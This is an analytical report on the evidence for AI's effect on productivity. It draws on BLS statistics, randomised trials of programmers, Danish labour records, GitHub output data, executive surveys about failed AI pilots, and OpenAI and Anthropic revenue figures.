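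It is harder to estimate how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Productivity growth has shifted by more than half a percentage point from one business cycle to the next, for reasons economists still debate. A rise of 0.5 points that lasted 14 years would therefore be statistically clear but could still have another cause, and waiting longer wouldn't solve this. Comparisons between industries, firms or workers can help because they show what happened over the same period to those who used AI less.

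Revisions add to the uncertainty. BLS has changed its estimates for each of these recent quarters:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The estimates for the first quarter of 2026 come from Quartz (2026), and the first figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from the January edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average revision is about 0.6 points, more than The Economist's estimate of AI's entire effect. Revisions to single quarters partly cancel out over time, but long-run averages are revised too. In March 2026, BLS raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because of the new jobs data. That 0.2-point revision is the same size as Britain's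 and nearly as large as the low end of The Economist's range.

### Is "no measured gain" still fair?

US output per hour is growing about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than it did between 2007 and 2019, but statisticians can't clearly attribute any of that gain to AI. In the national data, an AI contribution of a few tenths of a point would be indistinguishable from none. The industry evidence fits a small contribution better than it fits zero. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly credit AI for productivity improvements when they speak to investors, although the aggregate data don't clearly show this effect.

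The statistics are much better at ruling out large effects. If AI were already adding two percentage points a year to productivity growth, everything else that normally raises productivity would have to be adding almost nothing, yet productivity grew 1.5% a year even in the weak cycle before 2019. If we take Brynjolfsson's figures at face value and credit the whole gain to AI, it is adding about 1.3 points a year. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires roughly 27 extra points of economic growth. The first premise of the sceptical argument, that AI has added little so far, therefore holds whichever side is right about 2025.

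## What do experiments and workplace records show?

National statistics can't show how productive people would have been without AI. Experiments can estimate this better, because researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. Employers' records are also useful when they cover the same people before and after those people start using AI. Many of the most detailed studies are about programmers, who adopted AI early and whose work leaves a record.

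### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studies programmers partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

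The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took an average of about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected to finish 24% sooner, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. So the trial is decent evidence of a slowdown, but the size of that slowdown is very uncertain.

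These developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take relative to one another, but they were wrong about AI. This is a problem for other research because a lot of evidence about AI's benefits consists of workers' own estimates, including the time savings that the St. Louis Fed economists compared across industries.

Screen recordings showed the developers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

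- the developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complicated
- the AI was unreliable
- it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects

The tools' lack of unwritten knowledge supports Patel's view that models can't pick up a job the way people do. Amodei said that programmers rarely complain about Claude being unfamiliar with their code, but some of these developers made much the same complaint about early-2025 tools.

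The result may not apply to other kinds of programming. Becker and colleagues say AI could still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI finished 56% sooner, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the models' training data probably included many of those.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% sooner to 9% later. The new developers finished 4% sooner, with an interval from 15% sooner to 9% later. Both intervals include zero, so both are null results.

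METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the results could miss a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, nine of which take two hours with or without AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts his time from 38 hours to 20. If he keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, although only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably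 discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR repeated its experiment, but the results were hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly reported that METR could not repeat it because developers refused. According to the article, METR published a survey in May 2026 instead. METR has also considered shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Those trials would stop people from withholding tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

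The refusals are only weak evidence that AI had become more useful, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping, and some said it made the work easier. People may prefer an easier way of working even when it isn't faster. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

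For other occupations, some of the best evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations where chatbots can help with some of the work, including accountants, teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They surveyed workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

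The researchers compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats any extra change among the users as the effect of AI. If users' pay rose by 6% and other workers' pay by 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without AI.

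The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and laid off people at similar rates to other workplaces. But chatbots were already common. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a chatbot and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried chatbots at work, and 19% said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

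Most workers saved far less. The previous version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. About 85% of users spent some of the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. AI also created work. Teachers had to check for homework written by chatbots, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots.

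However, output can rise while pay and hours stay the same. A clerk who saves an hour and uses it to process more invoices has become more productive, but her hours and probably her pay don't change. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial results only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether output had risen. Even if a 3% time saving raised output by 3% and a third of that went into wages, pay would rise by just 1%, which is too small for the 2026 estimates to rule out. So the study is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed the Danish labour market by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about productivity.

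### From writing code to software that people use

Programming produces better records of output. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits. They then submit a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version of the code, and a colleague usually reviews the changes before they are added. When a version of the software is ready for users, they publish it as a release.

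Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured all these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, since many people in the same year might be using AI without leaving a public trace. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, agents that write code under supervision, and agents that work on a task alone and return with the result. These are the combined effects of adopting all three:

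| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't increased in any of them. MIT Sloan notes that neither downloads nor user reviews rose to match.

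The 180% figure averages each developer's percentage change, so it can be much larger than the growth in total commits. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The estimate for releases comes from a much smaller group, developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. Some of the drop between commits and releases could therefore reflect differences between the two groups of developers. The data also cover only public projects, so they miss the software that companies write for themselves.

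In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, but had increased programmers' quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized software company to track 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them completed per month. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

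The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among co-workers over the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with use. Two other, more cautious methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

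The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Working extra days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which fits METR's finding that AI helped little with big, mature projects.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

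Programmers didn't have to undo their changes any more often, which suggests that the company could cut back on human review without an immediate drop in quality. This is evidence against the assumption that review will always limit the gains from AI. But the study didn't measure bugs and design problems that cause trouble only much later. It also didn't measure whether the company's customer-support software became more valuable to the businesses that use it, and doubling the number of changes doesn't necessarily double that value.

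### Why gains shrink along the way

When AI speeds up one stage of production, the stages that people still do can hold back the rest. Economists call these stages weak links. Demirer and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while the amount of human work at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

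[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the earlier stage produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from AI can make up for a shortage of human work. If σ is zero, extra AI output can't make up for the shortage at all, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

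If θ is 0.5, a value assumed for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Past a certain point, an AI that writes code even faster makes almost no difference, and only faster or automated review would help. The formula leaves out that developers could also move time from writing code to reviewing it. Because Demirer and colleagues chose σ to fit the shrinking gains, the estimate describes the pattern well but doesn't prove that review causes it.

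Coordination is another weak link. People have to decide which features are worth building, check that their changes work together, and agree that a version is ready to release. More code can make each of these tasks harder.

Limited demand is a different kind of problem, because better AI may not solve it. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, however many are released. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps attract hardly any users, but couldn't tell whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Productivity can still rise when demand is flat. If a team publishes the same app in half the hours, its productivity has doubled, but a count of releases or downloads wouldn't show it.

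### How old are the models in these studies?

Researchers need time to collect data, and by the time they publish, developers have often moved on to better tools.

| Study | Data cover | AI tools | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | up to December 2024 | Chatbots, mainly ChatGPT | March 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in Cursor | July 2025 |
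| METR | from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code | February 2026 |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to early 2026 | Autocomplete from 2022; agents from 2025, when models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out | May 2026 |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Cursor and Claude Code, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | July 2026 |

The latest version of the Danish paper appeared in March 2026, but its data end before coding agents came into wide use. AI companies have since released newer models than any in the table. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR now thinks the effect has probably changed.

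Old results still help show a trend. In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and within a few years all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. But a smaller share of the gain reached users. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, about 3.6 times the rise in releases, while all the tools together raised commits by 180%, six times the rise in releases. Agents had become much better at producing code, but people still limited how much of it became finished software.

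The most important question about later systems is which stages they can take over. A trial of an assistant that writes code can't set an upper limit on the gains from a system that also reviews the code, tests it and decides when to publish, because that system would remove the human stages that held back the assistant. Finding out whether such systems exist yet requires tests of whole jobs rather than trials of assistance. If they do exist, they should first narrow the gap between commits and releases, and that change would appear in GitHub's records well before it affected national statistics.

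## Do failed company pilots show that AI cannot do the work?

Before adopting an AI product widely, a company usually runs a small trial, called a pilot, to see whether the product is worth having. In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. This would be evidence that AI can't do most work only if the figure is accurate and the pilots failed because the AI was too weak.

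### Where the 95% comes from

Fortune (2025) published the article that spread the claim. The article's source was Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, wrote that organisations had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of them were getting no return. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

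The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

Only 5% of organisations had succeeded with a custom tool, but the other 95% includes the 80% of organisations that had never piloted one. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risks, Wiblin points out that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The chart implies that four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot succeeded.

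Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. In the text beside the chart, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it counts as successful if it is in use beyond the pilot and has measurable targets. A tool that has such targets and that a claims department uses every day would meet the appendix's definition, but it could fail the other one if its savings were modest.

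The researchers also measured returns only six months after a pilot, yet they report that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. They acknowledge that this window may be too short and so understate success.

The sample is also small. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says the report contains no data to support the 95%. The chart gives percentages but no counts. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, 5% is two or three companies. Three successes among 52 organisations would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 16%, and three among the ten or so that ran pilots would be consistent with about 7% to 65%.

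The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents, two of them at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a start-up. They concluded that companies need AI agents that remember and learn, named NANDA as part of the solution, and advised companies to buy such systems rather than build their own. The report says the views are the authors' own but doesn't disclose these interests. They are a reason to want better data, though they don't make the conclusion wrong.

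The report shows at most that by mid-2025 few of these organisations had a custom AI tool that someone there credited with a large gain, so it can't show that 95% of pilots failed.

### Larger surveys of executives

Ten weeks after the Fortune article, a survey from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School seemed to show the opposite. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) reports its headline finding that 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI. *Accountable Acceleration* (Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, 2025) describes the survey as a 15-minute online questionnaire for leaders of American enterprises, conducted in June and July 2025. The NANDA researchers finished their work at almost the same time, so newer models can't explain the difference. The reported success rate depends heavily on who is asked and what counts as a return.

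*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better survey. It covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of the participants. The American and British panels are unpaid and verify that participants hold the jobs they claim, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

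About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Even if the other 11% had each gained 5%, the average gain across all firms would be only about 0.55% over three years.

The same executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%, so about half the gain would come from having fewer workers. American executives predict a 2.25% gain. These forecasts amount to roughly 0.5 and 0.75 percentage points a year, far short of a transformation.

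The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet only 37% of all respondents said AI had any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of profit, compared with 39% in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Only 6% in 2026 said that AI accounted for at least 5% of EBIT and had brought significant value.

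Some savings did appear below the company-wide level. About 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The pattern among programmers was similar, with code output rising far more than releases.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to present the gap between personal and company gains as one that better management could close. Its evidence is that nearly three-quarters of the most successful companies had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents came from the successful group, and companies may redesign their work because AI is already proving useful.

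### Why pilots fail

Companies expect some pilots to fail. If an insurer tries four tools for handling claims and keeps the best one, three of its four pilots have failed, and its claims desk may still run on AI. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cites a finding by S&P Global that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. That figure doesn't measure how many of those companies found something better.

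The causes of failure matter more than the failure rate. Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users how often they met various obstacles. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, followed by doubts about the quality of the AI's output. The others were awkward design, lack of support from senior executives and difficulty changing how people work.

We can sort these causes by asking whether a competent new employee would have failed in the AI's place. An employee would have failed without access to customer records, because a new claims handler can't handle claims without a login. Much the same is true of a pilot with no manager responsible for it. We learn little about the AI from either failure.

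Poor integration is less clear-cut. One buyer told the NANDA researchers that nobody would use a tool that didn't connect to Salesforce, the company's customer database. A person can use Salesforce without a special connection, by reading the screen and typing. An AI system that could do the same reliably would need much less integration, so some of what companies call an integration problem is a limit on what the AI can do.

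This also applies to what Challapally and colleagues call the "learning gap", their main explanation for failure. The report mostly uses the phrase to mean that the tools don't remember corrections, adapt to a company's habits or improve with use, which is close to the missing ability that Patel blames for slow adoption. Fortune instead describes the gap as people and organisations not understanding how to use the tools. The report lists model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back, but its main explanation is partly about capability.

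One lawyer's experience in the report illustrates both kinds of cause. Her firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, yet she preferred ChatGPT for drafting, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. The problem there was the product's design, since the model was good. But she didn't trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected, problems that better management at her firm wouldn't have fixed.

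### How far to trust executives

Executives can overstate AI's benefits. Those who approved the spending have a reason to think it worked, and employees who say they are more productive may be as mistaken as the programmers in METR's trial. Executives' forecasts have also been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. In Deloitte's survey for 2026, 25% of respondents worked at organisations that had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into regular use, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

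Executives can also miss real gains. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so most have little direct experience of it. Employees often use it without telling anyone. In the NANDA research, people at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, but only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. A gain of 0.5% at a firm with 200 employees equals the work of one person, which a chief executive could not distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

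Executives know their own sales and staff numbers. Yotzov and colleagues checked the British answers against company accounts and found a very close match. But no account records how much of a year's sales came from AI, so executives have to guess.

The choice of measure creates further errors. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. If a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many words with the same staff, and competition halves its prices, productivity has doubled but sales per employee haven't changed. The gain may not show up in profits either, because competition passes the savings on to customers. Profits also depend on the cost of the AI, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of it.

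### Could AI that replaces staff produce these results?

Suppose an AI system could do the entire job of a customer-support worker, and these workers make up 4% of a typical company's staff. A company that replaced them all and kept its sales steady would see sales per employee rise by about 4.2%, which its executives would notice. But if only 8% of companies had done this, the average gain across all companies would be about 0.33%, and 92% of executives would truthfully report no effect. The survey results are therefore compatible with AI that can fully replace people in one occupation but has done so at only a small share of firms.

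AI can also replace workers outside the company that adopts it. Some of the largest savings in the NANDA report, $2–10 million a year, came from ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. When a bank replaces an outside call centre with AI, its profits may rise, but its headcount and sales per employee stay the same because the lost jobs were at another company.

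The results are much harder to explain if companies had for years been able to buy AI that could do most office jobs cheaply. Challapally and colleagues' interviews with procurement managers, together with public records, suggested that companies take two to 18 months to go from requesting bids to using a product. If such AI had gone on sale in January 2024, even a buyer that took 18 months would have been using it by July 2025, months before Yotzov and colleagues began their survey. Many executives would have reported large staff cuts. Almost none did, which is good evidence that the AI systems of early 2024 couldn't do most office work.

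We can infer little from the same reasoning about a system that went on sale in late 2025, because most large companies would still have been testing it when those executives answered. McKinsey's survey came about six months later, when the fastest buyers could have finished testing. By then 31% of large companies were expanding their use of coding agents, but two-thirds of respondents reported that AI had caused little or no change in total employment.

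Headcount is a better test than profit here, because competition can erase the profit from replacing workers, but headcount will still be lower. In McKinsey's latest survey, 39% of respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce by mid-2027. If they overestimate by as much as the previous year's respondents did, about 17% will report cuts. A share close to 39% would be a sign that the newer systems were replacing people about as fast as executives had predicted.

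## What do revenue, usage and adoption add?

Spending on AI may provide evidence of its value before productivity statistics do. Anthropic published its October sales figure on 10 November, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes over a month to publish a quarter's productivity growth and then revises it. Few executives can say how AI has affected their profits, but any of them can find out what they paid for it, and a company that spends $1 million a year on AI presumably expects more than $1 million worth of work from it. Researchers also don't need to estimate what chatbot sales would have been without AI, since chatbots wouldn't exist without it.

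Sales record what buyers expected, however, and buyers can be wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic adds 13 times its last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month of subscription fees. In its share-sale prospectus, it put the result at about $81 billion on 31 October, roughly 14% more than a month earlier. No outside party has verified the figure.

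When a company is growing fast, its run rate is well above its booked revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, under standard accounting rules, was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The $9–10 billion that Amodei gave for 2025 was also a run rate. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that booked revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion.

OpenAI is a private company, so most figures for it come from unnamed people, and the figures conflict. In late September, Mills (2026) cited anonymous sources in *Scoop* for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, but cites no source.

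Other evidence favours the lower figure. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI said its run rate grew by more than 70% that quarter, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). A run rate that rose 70% to $50 billion would have started at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter. If it had reached $70 billion, the quarter's revenue would have been nearer $14 billion.

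The table also includes earlier figures from *Meet the father of Claude* (2026), by the investment firm InterCapital, and from *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), by PYMNTS.

| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2024 | $87 million | Investment firm's compilation |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion | Company's chief executive |
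| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | Company's chief executive gave $9–10 billion |
| Anthropic | Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Investment firm's compilation |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's prospectus |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | About $50 billion, or nearly $70 billion | Press reports with no named source |
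| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report with no named source |

The two companies' revenues add up to about $131 billion, but the companies count revenue differently. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to Anthropic's Claude models and keep a fee. Anthropic records those fees as a cost, which suggests that its revenue includes them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue in that period.

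### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and that almost 100 million of them pay. That is a very large number of users for a four-year-old product. But someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day, so the weekly total is weak evidence of how much people use it for work.

Anthropic's list of large customers is more informative, because about 85% of its revenue comes from businesses. The number of customers that bring in at least $100,000 a year grew from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that about 1,900 of them brought in more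 than $1 million each. The other 10,000 therefore spent between $100,000 and $1 million, roughly the cost of one to ten office workers, so a bank with 50,000 employees could be on the list and still use very little AI.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its figure is far below the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found among executives, partly because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. In late 2025 the bureau also changed its question from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share jumped as a result, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates how fast adoption grew.

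### How far revenue is from wages

The gap between AI labs' revenue and knowledge workers' wages, which Patel cited in December 2025 as evidence of weak models, has narrowed a lot in less than a year. If those wages are $30 trillion a year, they were about 1,000 times the two companies' combined run rate of about $29 billion at the end of 2025. They are now about 230 times the combined run rate, which has grown to $131 billion.

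The time needed to close the rest depends on the growth rate:

| Comparison | Gap | Years if revenue triples yearly | Years if it doubles yearly | Years if it grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates of $131 billion and wages of $30 trillion | 229-fold | 4.9 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four ($108 billion) and wages of $30 trillion | 278-fold | 5.1 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Run rates and $40 trillion | 305-fold | 5.2 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
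| Run rates and a tenth of wages ($3 trillion) | 23-fold | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

The $40 trillion is Anthropic's own estimate of the "economic value" of knowledge work in 2025. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that outsiders would struggle to verify it. Using $30 trillion instead, or booked revenue instead of run rates, changes the answer by only a few months, while assuming doubling instead of tripling changes it by about three years.

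The last row matters more, because employers wouldn't replace people with software that cost just as much. If competition pushed the price of AI down to a tenth of the wage, AI could be doing all knowledge work while its sellers earned $3 trillion. So the sceptics could be wrong even if AI revenue is far below wages.

### Why the trend may not continue

Revenue growth could slow sharply. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses figures from the prospectus to project next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues and $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates calculated from past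 results. The low figure is about equal to October's run rate, so it would mean that growth had nearly stopped, which six quarters of data can't rule out.

OpenAI reportedly expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). If EconoTimes is right that OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in October and November, that growth hasn't begun.

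AI revenue growth could also speed up. Most companies now buy AI from their software budgets, which are much smaller than their payrolls. If a system could do a claims handler's whole job, an insurer could spend part of its wage bill on AI, and revenue might then jump by more than past trends would predict.

Computing power would limit even that jump. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have a little over five gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026. He gave that estimate to Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), the interviewer quoted earlier, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of about a million office workers, who might earn $100,000 each. On those figures, ten gigawatts running perfect substitutes for office workers would do work worth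 about $1 trillion a year, a thirtieth of the wages in the comparison. The labs also need much of that computing for research. A million workers per gigawatt is a rough guess, but closing the gap within a few years would require far more chips, far more efficient software, or both.

Dylan Patel also notes that revenue can stall when labs hold back their best models for safety reasons, in which case sales would understate what those models can do.

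### Ways in which revenue misleads

Falling prices can hide growing use. If a lab halves its price and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, so its flat revenue run rate in the autumn doesn't prove that people stopped finding new uses for its models. Customers can also switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. Pinterest told investors that training open models on its own data had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92%. At that rate, a task that had earned a lab $100 would cost Pinterest less than $8, and perhaps none of that would go to the lab.

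**Unpaid benefits** don't appear in revenue either. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying for it. Paying customers may also gain much more than they spend. Dylan Patel argues that users keep most of the value. He thinks the trading firm Jane Street, for example, makes far more from the models than Anthropic earns from it. He may well be right, but he gives no figures for Jane Street's gains.

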